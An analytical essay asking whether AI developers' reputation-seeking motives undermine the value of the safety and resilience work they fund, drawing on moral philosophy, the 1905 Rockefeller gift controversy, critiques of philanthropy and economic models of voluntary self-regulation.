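# Whether reputation-seeking motives undermine the value of industry-funded AI safety work

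## AI developers' safety spending and the dispute over its value

Companies that develop artificial intelligence now pay for some of the protection against harms that their own products make possible. They fund AI safety research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend and to detect when they do not. They also fund defences outside the companies, such as disease surveillance and the repair of vulnerable software. Foundations that own shares in AI companies also contribute, as do individuals who grew rich from those shares. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that holds shares in OpenAI, has pledged a combined $25 billion to AI resilience and medical research.

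AI developers that fund safety work gain goodwill and political standing, and some of them presumably want both. A reputation-seeking motive is a wish for the good opinion of the public, customers, staff or officials, whatever else the developer wants. Critics suspect that this motive biases the research and that the funding wins leniency from regulators. Defenders answer that the work protects people regardless of who pays for it or why.

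### Societal resilience and why markets underpay for it

Societal resilience is society's capacity to prevent, withstand and recover from harms caused by widely available AI. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), an early statement of the idea, distinguishes two ways of reducing risk. The first changes the AI, for example by training a model to refuse dangerous requests or releasing it only in stages. The second takes the AI and its spread as given and changes the world around it. Bernardi and colleagues called a society's capacity to do the second "resilience". Climate policy has the same division, between cutting emissions and preparing for a warmer planet. They expected the first approach to weaken with time, because training a model to any given level of capability keeps getting cheaper and the number of developers to supervise keeps growing.

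Synthetic DNA is a good example. Laboratories order custom DNA from commercial suppliers, and an AI model that can coach someone through building a pathogen is less dangerous if that person cannot buy the parts. Suppliers therefore screen orders by checking who the customer is and comparing each sequence with a list of sequences linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. Hayley Severance and Jake Jordan of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, describe the latest American rules in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* A policy that the White House issued on 5 November 2026 requires anyone who receives federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code. The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories.

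Hospital software is the other example. In November 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) told organisations to repair a flaw in Java, one of the most widely used programming languages. Greig (2026) reported in *CISA warns of 'Java4Shell,' an AI-found Java bug* that an attacker could use the flaw to take over a server without a password. Oracle, which maintains the affected software, issued a fix the same day. According to Inquisitr's *U.S. hospitals patch Java flaw that could allow remote attacks* (2026), hospital technology teams still had to search internal networks, medical devices and internet-facing programs for the flaw, and copies of Java can be built into other companies' products without appearing in any inventory.

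Both defences have the commercial weakness that their providers cannot charge everyone who benefits. When a supplier turns away a dangerous order, for example, everyone is safer, including its competitors. Economists call a benefit that nobody can withhold from non-payers a public good. Suppose that ten thousand organisations run the same software, and that finding and repairing its flaws would cost $10 million and spare each of them $5,000 in expected losses. The repair would be worth $50 million in total, yet no single organisation has reason to contribute more than $5,000. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, applies the same reasoning to resilience in general, where individual parties tend to underinvest because the benefits are diffuse.

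Competition makes the problem worse for DNA suppliers. Severance and Jordan note that the preamble to the new American policy acknowledges that responsible firms have had to compete with firms that skip the safeguards. The problem is milder for hospitals, because a hospital that installs a patch protects its own patients first. Still, many hospitals are badly defended, and Geller (2026), in *Experts say healthcare faces cybersecurity crisis*, attributed the danger to regulatory failures, tight funding and industry consolidation.

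A separate problem is that AI developers bear only some of the potential cost of the risks they create, and other people bear the rest, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank on security policy, warned that the costs of misuse could become "national security externalities", meaning costs that a sale imposes on people who had no part in it. Its suggested remedies include clearer legal liability and more transparency. A gift can contribute to the pooled money that a public good needs, but it does much less about an externality, because the developer still chooses how much to give and still does not pay for the damage.

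### Four kinds of contribution

A company pays for its own grants from its budget, and its managers choose the recipients. One example is Microsoft and OpenAI's $2 million Societal Resilience Fund, which supports work such as research on watermarking AI-generated media. Companies also make gifts in kind. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives organisations that build or maintain critical systems the use of a frontier model for cyber defence, which may be worth more to them than cash.

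Grants from a foundation that holds an AI developer's shares are less directly tied to the developer than its own spending is. The foundation has its own charitable purpose and can pay for work that the developer would not. But if its endowment consists of the developer's shares, the endowment's value rises and falls with the company's, so a rule that hurt the business would also shrink the grants.

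Gifts from people who got rich from shares in AI companies are harder to generalise about. An early employee who sold all their shares and left years ago may want nothing from regulators, but a founder who still runs the company is in much the same position as the company, even when donating personally.

Companies can make voluntary commitments about their conduct without donating money. At the Seoul summit, AI companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which include promises to reduce chemical, biological and nuclear risks. In September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord, another set of voluntary promises. An article in TIME attributed the Seoul promises to both genuine concern and the risk of legal liability, which is probably the usual mix of motives. Commitments should be considered separately from grants because they cover what a law would cover. A promise to test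 AI models, unlike a grant for disease surveillance, looks like a substitute for rules on training them.

### What a company gains

Much of the return on safety spending is legitimacy, the belief among the public and officials that a company deserves freedom to operate. Legitimacy is useful commercially as well as politically, since customers hand sensitive work to suppliers they trust. Visible safety spending also helps a company recruit the scarce researchers who worry about AI risk. Joint projects bring company staff into regular contact with officials. In the AI Cyber Challenge, for example, leading AI companies work with the US government on securing critical software.

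The same act can serve the public and promote the company. In October 2026 Google announced that its Gemini 4 Argon model had found a critical flaw in hospital software used worldwide (Bruce 2026, *Google says new Gemini model found critical flaw in hospital software*). A repair would protect patients' data, and the announcement advertises the model. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, observed in *Who Pays?* that Anthropic's valuation and the demand for its Claude models boomed after it released Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, because the company supplied both the largest threat and the main remedy. However, this is weak evidence for the value of goodwill, because customers might have wanted a more capable model anyway.

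Critics care most about the relief from political pressure that companies gain. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) compares some collaborations between technology companies and academics to greenwashing, in which a firm publicises small environmental gestures. Its example is Social Science One, through which Facebook shared data with researchers after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over misuse of personal data. Other researchers in the field saw the project as an attempt to win favourable coverage and ease political pressure. Their judgement concerns Facebook's motive, which is not enough to show whether the pressure actually eased.

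### The two positions

Supporters of this spending judge it by its results. Repairing a hospital's server makes the hospital safer, even if the company paying for the repair hopes for good press. Supporters also see the reputational motive as useful, because a company cannot recover the cost of a public good by selling it and so needs some other reason to pay. Society can easily offer praise, they argue, and withholding it would give companies one less reason to fund such work.

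Defenders of industry-funded safety work add that without company money, there would often be no money. In *Why blocking AI models won't stop the cyber threats they create* (CyberScoop, 2026), Jessica Ji and Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology write that the federal government cut CISA's resources and that AI companies filled the gap with projects such as Glasswing and OpenAI's Patch the Planet. The companies also have the models that find the security flaws. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Wojciech Zaremba argues that the OpenAI Foundation's cybersecurity money should go mainly to important organisations that cannot afford to defend themselves, because large firms can.

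Private action may also lead to public action. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, traces DNA screening from a voluntary industry practice to executive and legislative action, and attributes its momentum partly to industry support for binding requirements. Major American suppliers have endorsed a law that would cover the whole market. Similarly, the Center for Data Innovation (2026) treated Project Glasswing as a reason for the government to do more, and urged it to extend the same defences to energy, water, transport and healthcare.

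Critics can accept that the money repaired all those servers and still object to what it leaves unchanged. Bernardi and colleagues define resilience in a way that holds fixed which AI systems developers build and how they spread, so a developer that funds resilience is paying for the remedy that doesn't affect its product. Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026), who favour resilience work, caution in *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* that technology companies have used the word in promotional material about their philanthropy and in arguments against regulation. Used that way, it can make the technology seem inevitable and shift the burden of adjustment to everyone downstream. They also note that a company makes society more vulnerable simply by spreading its products, especially into critical infrastructure. That added vulnerability has to be weighed against the benefits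 of the company's funding.

Industry money can do damage even if no one behaves dishonestly. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe industrial selection, in which a company funds sincere researchers whose topics or methods already suit it and then leaves them alone. Those researchers publish more, rise faster, and go on to edit journals and review other people's work. Ji and Lohn think companies have reason to invest in defence only up to a point, because their incentive is to limit liability and bad publicity rather than to secure the country. Finding a flaw makes a good announcement, but they argue that the harder job is making sure a patch works and installing it on fragile, understaffed systems that have to run without a break.

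The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts several industry-linked funding commitments in the tens of millions of dollars, compared with $33.9 billion of private investment in generative AI in 2024 alone. If a binding rule would cost a developer billions, gifts of that size would be financially worthwhile even if they delayed the rule by only a year.

These positions differ less than they seem to. Zaremba models AI resilience on the history of fire and electricity safety, in which protection came from building codes and public investment as well as private testing laboratories. Ji and Lohn welcome the companies' help but insist that it cannot replace the government's. Bak-Coleman and colleagues reject an absolute firewall between industry and academia. The remaining dispute is mostly about what would have happened if the company had kept its money.

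Additionality is the share of a contribution's results that would not have happened without it. Crowding out occurs when private money or action causes others, especially governments, to do less. In October 2026 the US government launched Project Lifeline 250, a pilot that offers rural hospitals free help with cybersecurity (Geller, 2026, *US launches program to deliver free cybersecurity help to rural hospitals*). An AI company that offered the same help could have three different effects, even with the same motive. If it helped hospitals that the pilot would have reached anyway, its additionality would be close to zero. If officials saw the offer and cancelled the pilot, that would be crowding out. If it helped hospitals that the pilot would never reach, nearly everything it achieved would be additional.

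According to Ji and Lohn, the cuts at CISA came before the companies stepped in, so company money did not cause them. That money might still make restoring the budget seem less urgent, but Ji and Lohn do not measure whether it has.

### Four effects to add up

The value of safety spending depends first on how much protection it adds beyond what would have existed anyway, which dollar totals measure poorly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found little concrete evidence on how well most resilience measures work against AI risks. Some measures can also increase the risk, since a tool that finds software flaws for defenders also finds them for attackers. Karolis Kaciulis, an engineer at the security company Surfshark, warned during the Java episode that patching so much so fast makes systems less stable.

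Industry funding can also change what researchers study and conclude. The change can be useful if the money opens up a neglected subject, or harmful if it draws researchers away from questions that might embarrass the funder.

Company spending on AI safety crowds out public effort when it leads officials not to restore a budget or never to start a public programme. It can also increase public effort if a company's project shows officials what is possible.

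The last concern is that voluntary action can make binding rules less likely, weaker or later. This is a loss only to the extent that the rules would have worked, but it can outweigh the other effects. For example, a set of grants might cut the yearly harm from AI misuse by 2 per cent for five years, while a binding rule would cut it by 20 per cent. The grants would prevent a tenth of one year's harm, but if they also delayed the rule by six months, they would allow the same amount of harm and have no net benefit. If legislators were never going to pass the rule, almost all of the grants' benefit would remain.

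Each kind of evidence bears on at least one of these effects, but no single study measures all four. Economic models and opinion experiments deal mainly with delay and displacement. Comparisons of industry-funded and independent studies deal with research. Statistics on voluntary programmes can show whether members cause less harm than non-members, but not whether a law would have passed without the programmes. Case histories from older industries touch on all four effects, but each happened only once. Moral argument addresses a separate question, which is whether a self-interested motive makes a gift less worthy in itself or matters only as a clue to its effects.

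## Whether a donor's motive affects what a gift is worth

### Mill and Kant on doing good for selfish reasons

John Stuart Mill argued in *Utilitarianism* that a man who saves a stranger from drowning does the right thing even if he only hopes for a reward. The Reverend J. Llewellyn Davies objected. Suppose, he said, that a man jumps into the sea to escape a tyrant, and the tyrant pulls him out in order to torture him. Mill replied that Davies had confused motive with intention. Intention is what a person wills to do, and the tyrant intends to torture the man, with the rescue as only the first step. Motive is the feeling that makes a person will something. A motive that doesn't change what someone does has no effect on whether the act is right, though it may change our opinion of the person.

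Suppose an AI company pays for a safety study because its managers want praise. Their motive is selfish, but on Mill's view the grant can still be a good act. If they pay for the same study to show it to legislators and defeat a bill, they intend something further. The grant is then one step in a larger act, and anyone judging it has to consider the bill's defeat too.

Kant, in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, describes a merchant who charges everyone, even a child, the same price. The customers get honest service, but the merchant is honest because it is good for business, and Kant denies that such conduct has moral worth. The philosopher Velleman contrasts this merchant with a shopkeeper who would like to shortchange people and refrains only because it is forbidden. For Kant, the shopkeeper's honesty does have moral worth. Kant also considers people who serve the common good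 out of a love of honour, a motive close to the one critics suspect AI developers of having. Their conduct, he writes, "deserves praise and encouragement, but not esteem". Defenders of company-funded safety work could accept that verdict, since they ask only for praise and encouragement.

Mill and Kant are judging the giver, so neither argument settles whether a charity should take the money. Accepting a gift is a separate act with its own consequences. Kant's customers, for example, do nothing wrong by buying from the prudent merchant.

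### The "tainted money" dispute of 1905

In March 1905 the American Board of Commissioners for Foreign Missions, which ran the Congregational churches' overseas missions, announced a gift of $100,000 from John D. Rockefeller, the head of Standard Oil. Most of it was for five schools and colleges in Asia and the Balkans. Within days, dozens of Congregationalist ministers denounced the decision to accept it, according to Libson's *Faith in Money* (2016). They objected to how Rockefeller had made his fortune. Among other things, he had driven competing railroads out of business by moving Standard Oil's freight to railroads he controlled.

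The best-known opponent was Washington Gladden, a pastor in Columbus, Ohio, and a leader of the Social Gospel, a movement to rebuild business and society on Christian principles. Conley (1969), in *Shall Ill-Gotten Gains Be Sought for Christian Purposes?*, reconstructs his campaign. Gladden told his congregation that taking the money would make millions of honest people despise the churches. He also thought that relying on such donors endangered academic freedom in colleges and free speech in churches.

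The Conversation's *How a 1905 debate about tainted Rockefeller money* collects the replies. A subcommittee of the board held that it was not responsible for money before receiving it. Graham Taylor, a Chicago minister and reformer, thought a gift was separable from the person who had acquired the money. The editors of the *Outlook*, a religious newspaper, warned that rich people would stop giving if charities investigated their lives. An anonymous letter writer argued that the missionaries would use the money better than Rockefeller would.

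The board then had to admit that it had let the public believe Rockefeller volunteered the gift, when its own agent had pursued him for at least two years. An Ohio newspaper complained that the board had also spent nearly half the money before announcing the gift.

Gladden took his objection to the board's annual meeting in Seattle that September. His resolution would have barred the board's officers from soliciting or inviting gifts from people whose fortunes were generally believed to come from immoral or socially harmful methods. He made an exception for gifts without publicity, and said a rich man willing to give in secret could easily do so. He objected to a donor coming forward and asking the board to accept the gift publicly and formally. He also said he had not attacked anyone's motives.

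The most famous quarrel over a suspect gift was about where the money came from and what the donor gained by giving it openly. Taylor's reply answers the first objection but does little to answer the second, because a public gift carries the donor's name.

The board shelved both Gladden's resolution and a rival one, and kept the money. The Conversation reports that only 25 of 189 members sided with Gladden, but that the board later tacitly agreed to avoid donors as controversial as Rockefeller. Conley thinks this kind of agitation also led companies to set up the forerunners of modern public relations departments, a result Gladden is unlikely to have wanted.

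### Endorsement, dependence and donor power

The modern version of Gladden's complaint about publicity is that donors use gifts to launder their reputations. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, argued that institutions may take money from criminals, but only anonymously, so that the gift does not improve the donor's reputation. His reason, quoted in Quartz's *Is it ever OK to take donations from people like Jeffrey Epstein*, is that "whitewashing works". He observed that people who know little about Rockefeller or Carnegie think nothing bad of them.

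A researcher named Sievers told Quartz that non-profits depend on public trust, and that one which hides a donor to protect its own reputation violates that trust. Requiring anonymity would also mostly just stop AI developers' gifts, since a company that gives to win goodwill has no reason to give in secret. Readers of a safety study need to know who paid for it, too. Recipients of this money therefore have to accept that taking it gives the donor some endorsement. How much that endorsement matters depends on the recipient. An AI developer gains more from being associated with a respected safety researcher than with a food bank, and the public loses more if the added credibility helps to delay a useful rule.

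Another objection applies even to donors with excellent motives. In *Private Virtues, Public Vices*, Saunders-Hastings (2022) argues that we should judge philanthropy by its wider political consequences as well as its benefits. In a Prindle Institute interview (*Emma Saunders-Hastings*, 2022), she says a beneficial gift can still do harm by giving a rich donor control over matters on which citizens should have an equal say, or by creating a relationship in which recipients are expected to defer to the donor's ideas about what is good for them.

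Her example of the first harm is the Gates Foundation's offer of money to American states applying for federal education grants. To get the money, states had to show that they were following the foundation's priorities for school reform. Neither side was being selfish, since the foundation wanted better schools and the officials wanted more money for them. Yet a private donor gained leverage over public policy, much as a campaign contributor might. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, has similarly argued that large-scale philanthropy is an exercise of power that calls for scrutiny more than gratitude.

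The second harm often appears when donors give goods instead of cash because they do not trust recipients to spend money well. But Saunders-Hastings thinks donating vaccines can be perfectly respectful in a country where money alone would not buy them. An AI company's gift of access to an unreleased model for finding software flaws is similar, because a hospital could not buy that access elsewhere. Credits for a product already on sale are harder to defend, since cash would let the recipient choose a competitor's product or none at all.

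She proposes limiting tax deductions to gifts without restrictions on their use. Some AI industry funding already comes close to this. *Supporting Communities* (2026) reports that the OpenAI Foundation is giving $50 million in unrestricted grants to 163 American non-profits, which may use any AI tool or none. That removes much of the worry about deference, but the foundation still chose the recipients and the three fields they work in, so the worry about who sets priorities remains.

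### Taking the money with open eyes

One reply to all these objections is that refusing a gift leaves the work undone. In 1906, according to the Record-Herald's *Rockefeller Millions for Children Spurned* (1906), Judge Lindsey of the Denver juvenile court turned down $5 million from Rockefeller for a national children's organisation. That was fifty times the missionary gift. His refusal kept Rockefeller's name off the project, which still needed the money.

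Political theorists take this reply seriously. The philosopher Theodore Lechterman holds that public institutions should decide matters of basic justice even where private providers would do the job well. Saunders-Hastings, in *Response to Theodore M. Lechterman's Review of Private Virtues, Public Vices*, asks how just and democratic those institutions must be before they can claim a monopoly, especially if public funding is inadequate. Lechterman concedes that private donors may sometimes have to stand in for government, but says they should give the people affected a say, treat the arrangement as temporary and avoid diverting effort from repairing the public institution. On his view, help from the AI companies that stepped in after the cuts at CISA is welcome so long as it doesn't become the reason for leaving the cuts in place.

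Richard Tofel, who used to run the business side of the non-profit newsroom ProPublica, reaches a similar position from practical experience. Tofel (2026), in *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI*, says that OpenAI has given American newsrooms $25 million in cash over the past few years, far more than Microsoft or Google has. Some of it went through the American Journalism Project and the Lenfest Institute, both of which have been his consulting clients. He argues that newsrooms should not refuse the money, because a newsroom that vets its donors invites doubt about whether it can cover the rejected ones fairly, and seems to endorse the rest.

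But Tofel thinks OpenAI almost certainly regards its giving as marketing and public relations, which may encourage people to adopt its products and perhaps weaken support for regulation and taxes that he considers urgent. OpenAI is also fighting the newsrooms in court over its use of their work. The sums are small for the company, and Tofel notes that it spent about as much trying to influence a single Manhattan congressional primary as it had given newsrooms through Lenfest over several years.

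He therefore attaches conditions. Newsrooms should tell readers when an AI company paid for a tool, even through an intermediary. The more money they take from AI companies, the more they should spend on holding those companies to account. They should also leave the money out of their long-term plans, because it could stop at any time.

One recipient's experience supports this qualified acceptance. Werdmuller took part in the OpenAI-funded Lenfest programme as ProPublica's technology director. In *The Lenfest AI Collaborative has additional funding* (2026), he writes that he has no regrets and never felt he had to abandon the newsroom's careful approach to AI. His account is good evidence that the programme did not pressure him, but weaker evidence about newsrooms with less money and confidence. Tofel also worries that editors who depend on a donor may be less critical of it without being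 asked. Lenfest is becoming more dependent on OpenAI, which has pledged another $10 million, half of it in product credits, and is the only funder of the new round (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships*).

### What a motive predicts

Tofel uses motive to argue that OpenAI's payments will probably end, not that a reporter's salary is worth less because OpenAI paid it. He bases this on what other technology companies did. Facebook funded news and then stopped. Google largely reversed course once, in his view, it met too little gratitude and too much support for regulation, especially in Canada.

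Mill and Kant both left room for this use of motive. Mill thought a motive matters especially when it indicates a "bent of character" from which useful or harmful acts are likely to follow. Kant called good conduct without a moral motive "contingent and precarious", because the same motive will at other times lead to bad conduct. For example, a merchant who is honest out of prudence in a busy market may cheat a stranger passing through an empty one.

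Suppose two people hold equal stakes in the same AI company, and each pledges $2 million a year for five years to put air filters in schools and study how well they work. One wants fewer people to fall ill, while the other wants to be known as someone who protects children. For the first two years, the projects are identical and prevent the same number of infections. It would be silly to value one set of filters less because of its donor's motive.

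In the third year, the researchers on both projects find that the company's AI model can help an attacker defeat the filters. They conclude that filters cannot make up for weak restrictions on the model. Both donors own the same number of shares, so the finding costs them the same amount. The first donor still has a reason to pay, because the research shows where people are unprotected. The second was paying for good publicity and is now getting bad publicity. That donor might cancel the last three years of funding, or attract less attention by dropping the research and continuing to buy filters.

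If the second donor cancels, the project receives $4 million instead of $10 million. If the schools had estimated a 30 per cent chance of such a finding followed by cancellation, they should have valued the pledge at $8.2 million from the start. Even that figure is too high, because the money disappears when the research has found something important.

The motive would have affected smaller decisions before then. A donor who wants recognition will tend to favour installing new filters in schools over replacing them four years later, because an installation makes a better photograph, even though a clogged filter protects nobody. Ji and Lohn worry about the same problem in software, where they think companies have more reason to announce a flaw than to see the patch through.

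Motive does not perfectly predict whether a donor will keep funding the research, though. The sincere donor has also lost money, and may leave after finding reasons to doubt the research or deciding that malaria nets would save more lives. The donor who wants a good name may stay if cancelling would look like an attempt to silence the researchers, but that depends on whether anyone would notice. A donor who made a public pledge to a well-known university would find it hard to withdraw unnoticed, while one who renews a small grant each year could choose not to renew it.

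The recipient can also make the donor's motive matter less. If both donors hand over all $10 million at the start to an independent trustee, and the researchers have a contractual right to publish, neither donor can respond to the finding by withdrawing money. The two gifts are then worth about the same to the schools until the five years end and the recipient has to ask for more money.

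## Economic models of voluntary action taken to avoid regulation

A trustee and a right to publish can protect a research project from a donor who changes course, but they can't stop a legislator from seeing the gift and deciding that a law can wait. Economists have studied this problem mainly through pollution, which companies can cut before anyone forces them to. In most of their models, a company acts voluntarily because it expects doing nothing to cost it more, not out of kindness.

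### Doing enough to keep citizens from organising

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, model a contest between polluting companies and the citizens who suffer from the pollution. The companies first choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily. The citizens then decide whether to organise, which takes time and money. If they do, both sides lobby, and the resulting standard depends on how hard each side lobbies. If they don't organise, they get only the voluntary cut.

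Suppose, using invented numbers, that each percentage point of pollution removed is worth $1 million to the citizens, and that a $20 million campaign would win a law requiring a 50 per cent cut. The campaign would leave them $30 million better off. Now suppose the companies cut pollution by 31 per cent before the campaign starts. A campaign would then add only 19 points, worth $19 million, which is less than its $20 million cost. The citizens therefore don't campaign, and their $31 million benefit is $1 million more than a campaign would have left them. The companies make a smaller cut than the law would have required, and both sides gain because neither spends money on a political fight.

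A company normally deters a competitor from entering its market by threatening it with losses. In Maxwell and colleagues' model, companies instead deter citizens from organising by making them better off, and the citizens benefit even if they organise anyway.

This good result depends on several conditions. Organising has to be affordable. If a campaign cost $60 million, the citizens would not start one and the companies would do nothing. The voluntary cut also must not weaken a later campaign. Suppose legislators lose interest once they see the companies acting, so that a campaign could now win a total cut of only 40 per cent. A voluntary cut of just over 20 per cent would then be enough to stop the citizens from campaigning. They would gain about $20 million instead of $30 million, leaving them worse off than if the companies had been unable to act first.

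The citizens must also know how much the companies have actually cut pollution. If they believe the cut is 31 per cent when it is really 15, they do not campaign, and they get half of what a campaign would have won them. Smokestack emissions are fairly easy to check, but it is much harder to check whether an AI developer's grants have made a cyberattack less likely.

There is some evidence that people respond roughly as the model assumes. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* describes experiments in which modest voluntary programmes dissuaded voters, activists and officials from seeking stricter rules. Maxwell and colleagues used membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation, and found that growth in membership led firms to release fewer toxic chemicals. This supports the claim that the threat of regulation makes firms put in more effort, but it cannot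 show whether citizens ended up better off than they would have been under a law.

### Why a regulator might wait

Those citizens decide only once, but a regulator can act this year, next year or never. In *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, Egorov and Harstad (2017) model a company and a regulator that can each move at any time. The game ends when the company permanently regulates itself or the regulator imposes a rule. Both prefer self-regulation to a rule, because a rule brings inspections and paperwork. But the company would most like neither to happen, which is the outcome the regulator likes least.

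The regulator would wait if it knew the company would soon regulate itself, but the company would not bother if it knew the regulator would wait. In the only stable outcome, each side acts at an unpredictable moment and is just likely enough to act that the other is indifferent between acting now and waiting.

The 2015 working-paper version, Egorov and Harstad (2015), gives the formula for the average wait. Let *s* be the yearly benefit of self-regulation as the regulator sees it, and *q* the yearly cost of enforcing a rule. Let *c* be the company's yearly cost of behaving well, *k* its extra cost of paperwork under a rule, and *i* the discount rate, the rate at which both sides mark down future costs and benefits. Then

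expected delay = 1 / [*i* × (*c*/*k* + *s*/*q* − 1)].

Suppose *s* is $10 million, *q* is $2 million, *c* is $4 million, *k* is $1 million and the discount rate is 5 per cent. The average wait is two and a half years, and the company and the regulator are equally likely to end it. The company gains the equivalent of $1 million a year, since it does no worse than if it had regulated itself at once and avoided the paperwork. The regulator does no better than if it had imposed the rule on the first day, because the delay cancels out what it hoped to save on enforcement. The people whom the rule would protect lose about 11 per cent of its value because of the wait, and they save nothing on enforcement.

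If the cost of enforcement, *q*, doubles to $4 million, the average wait grows to about 3.6 years and, surprisingly, the chance that it ends in a government rule rises from 50 to 73 per cent. A regulator that finds rules expensive will tolerate a slower company, so the company slows down and the regulator has to step in more often.

The results reverse when there is no active regulator. In this version of Egorov and Harstad's model, the company instead faces an activist group that can start and end a boycott. The boycott hurts both sides, and each hopes the other will give way. Being able to regulate itself now makes the company worse off, because activists would have no reason to target it if it had nothing to concede. The activists gain, because voluntary action is the only protection available.

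In 1995, Shell abandoned its plan to sink the Brent Spar, an old oil storage platform, after two months of protest during which sales at its German petrol stations fell by as much as 40 per cent. Boycotts over Nestlé's marketing of infant formula went on for years without producing any credible voluntary change, and governments eventually intervened. According to LSE's *Boycotts are more likely to be effective* (2018), boycotts work best in competitive industries, where customers can easily buy elsewhere, while disputes in concentrated industries are more likely to end in regulation. AI is hard to classify this way because only a handful of companies make the strongest models, but users can switch between them in minutes.

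An AI company's voluntary restraint could therefore be a clear gain in a country whose government was never going to act, but harmful where it delays a rule the government would otherwise have made. This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that self-regulation is permanent and protects people as well as a rule would. In the model, a company that cannot make a believable commitment is regulated immediately. Yearly grants and voluntary testing promises are far from permanent. A regulator that treated them as permanent would delay the rule and get much less in return than the model assumes.

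### Agreements that nobody can enforce

Most voluntary agreements between governments and companies are not legally binding. Glachant (2007), in *Non-Binding Voluntary Agreements*, asks whether these agreements can still do better than a law, given that companies also lobby to weaken laws.

His model has a public-spirited regulator, a polluter, and a legislature whose members care about public welfare and campaign contributions. The regulator and the polluter negotiate a target, and the polluter then decides whether to meet it. If it does not, the regulator asks for a law, and the polluter pays legislators to weaken it. The polluter will keep the agreement only if doing so costs less than the law and the lobbying combined, discounted because they come later.

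An earlier version, *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement* (Glachant, 2004), uses a simple cost curve that makes the comparison easy to calculate. Let *w*, between 0 and 1, be the weight that legislators place on public welfare rather than contributions. Let *d* be what the polluter would pay today to avoid a dollar of cost in the next period. If the ideal cut in pollution is 100 units, the law delivers 100*w*, and the strictest agreement that the polluter would honour delivers 100√(*wd*). This agreement is stricter than the law whenever *d* is larger than *w*.

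If *w* is 0.64, the law delivers 64 units. A patient polluter (*d* = 0.81) would honour an agreement of 72 units, accepting the tougher target because the agreement spares it the cost of lobbying. An impatient polluter (*d* = 0.49) would honour only 56. If lobbying is much more effective and *w* falls to 0.16, the law delivers only 16 units, and the patient polluter would honour an agreement of 36.

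This fits the 2007 article's conclusion that non-binding agreements can improve on legislation when lobbying is very effective and neither side discounts the future heavily. But it is not a reason to want a legislature that lobbyists can easily sway. In the last case, the agreement beats the law by a wider margin than in the first but delivers half as much, because a weak law is also a weak punishment for breaking the agreement.

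Glachant also shows that the polluter will sign any agreement, however strict, because signing postpones the law even if the polluter never means to comply. A signature alone is therefore poor evidence of good faith. The critical assumption is that the regulator notices a broken agreement and can still obtain a law afterwards. Slow detection lowers *d*, just as impatience does. If the polluter discounts costs by 10 per cent a year and the law takes four years to arrive, *d* falls to about 0.66, and the agreement is only slightly better than the law when *w* is 0.64.

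Companies often make unilateral pledges before any negotiation begins. Fleckinger and Glachant (2010), in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate*, include this step and find that a pledge's value depends on how the regulator responds. In their model, a law is more likely to pass if the regulator puts more effort into it. A pledge reduces that effort because the law would then bring less improvement.

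Voluntary action can increase the expected net benefit even when it makes a law less likely. Suppose a law is worth $100 million, and a 50 per cent chance of passing it costs the regulator $25 million in effort, while a 40 per cent chance costs $16 million. Without voluntary action, the regulator aims for 50 per cent and expects a net benefit of $25 million. If the company first takes voluntary action worth $20 million, the regulator might aim for 40 per cent. The expected net benefit then rises to $36 million, because the public keeps the benefit of the voluntary action if the law fails.

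The pledge does harm if the regulator then negotiates an agreement. The threat of a law gives the regulator its bargaining power, and the company will make a pledge only if weakening that threat gets it an easier target. Any pledge it makes therefore leaves the public worse off. If the regulator's effort changes how strict the law is but not whether it passes, a pledge leaves the public no better or worse off. So anyone applying the model to AI would need to know what officials were planning before the companies made their promises.

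### Giving to improve an image

Bénabou and Tirole study reputation directly in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*. People in their model differ in how much they care about others and about money, and most also want to look generous. Observers see the good deed but not the reason for it, and rewards and publicity make the reason harder to guess.

Suppose two companies out of ten would fund safety research even if nobody noticed, and a well-publicised award persuades six more to do so. Funding the research used to show that a company cared, but now only one funder in four would have paid without the award, so each is admired less. If the loss of admiration is large enough, some of the original funders may stop. Bénabou and Tirole show that a reward can reduce the total amount of good behaviour. This form of crowding out differs from the displacement of public money.

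Companies may also copy each other's giving or hold back, depending on how the audience judges them. If people mainly admire the few who give, each new donor reduces the honour and makes the next gift less attractive. But if people mainly look down on the few who refuse, each new donor makes refusal more embarrassing. This could help a voluntary commitment spread through an industry, though companies that sign to avoid embarrassment may not comply.

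A donor who wants recognition favours new air filters over replacements because an image depends on what the audience can see. That preference can leave the public worse off. Suppose two projects cost $10 million each. A public demonstration prevents $20 million of harm and brings the company $12 million of goodwill, while quiet maintenance of old software prevents $60 million of harm and brings $1 million of goodwill. A company that wanted only goodwill would pay for the demonstration, and the public would miss out on $40 million more protection. Independent evaluations would make the maintenance more attractive to the company if people read them.

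### What happens when the threat goes away

In each of the political models, the company acts only if it faces a believable threat from a citizens' campaign, a regulator or a legislature. If its voluntary effort removes that threat, the company no longer has a reason to continue.

Whether that matters depends on how easily the company can stop. In Egorov and Harstad's model, the company cannot reverse its decision, so people keep the protection after the regulator loses interest, whereas the polluter in Glachant's model can break its agreement at any time, so the threat of regulation has to continue after it signs. AI safety spending includes both lasting and reversible efforts. A software repair lasts, at least until someone finds another flaw, but a grant programme needs money every year, and a company can quietly drop a promise to test its models.

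Suppose a developer gives $20 million a year to safety work while a bill is before the legislature. The bill fails in the second year, partly because the gifts have reassured people, and the developer stops giving in the third. The public has received $40 million of safety work but has no law. Anyone who judged the programme by its first two years would have thought it a success.

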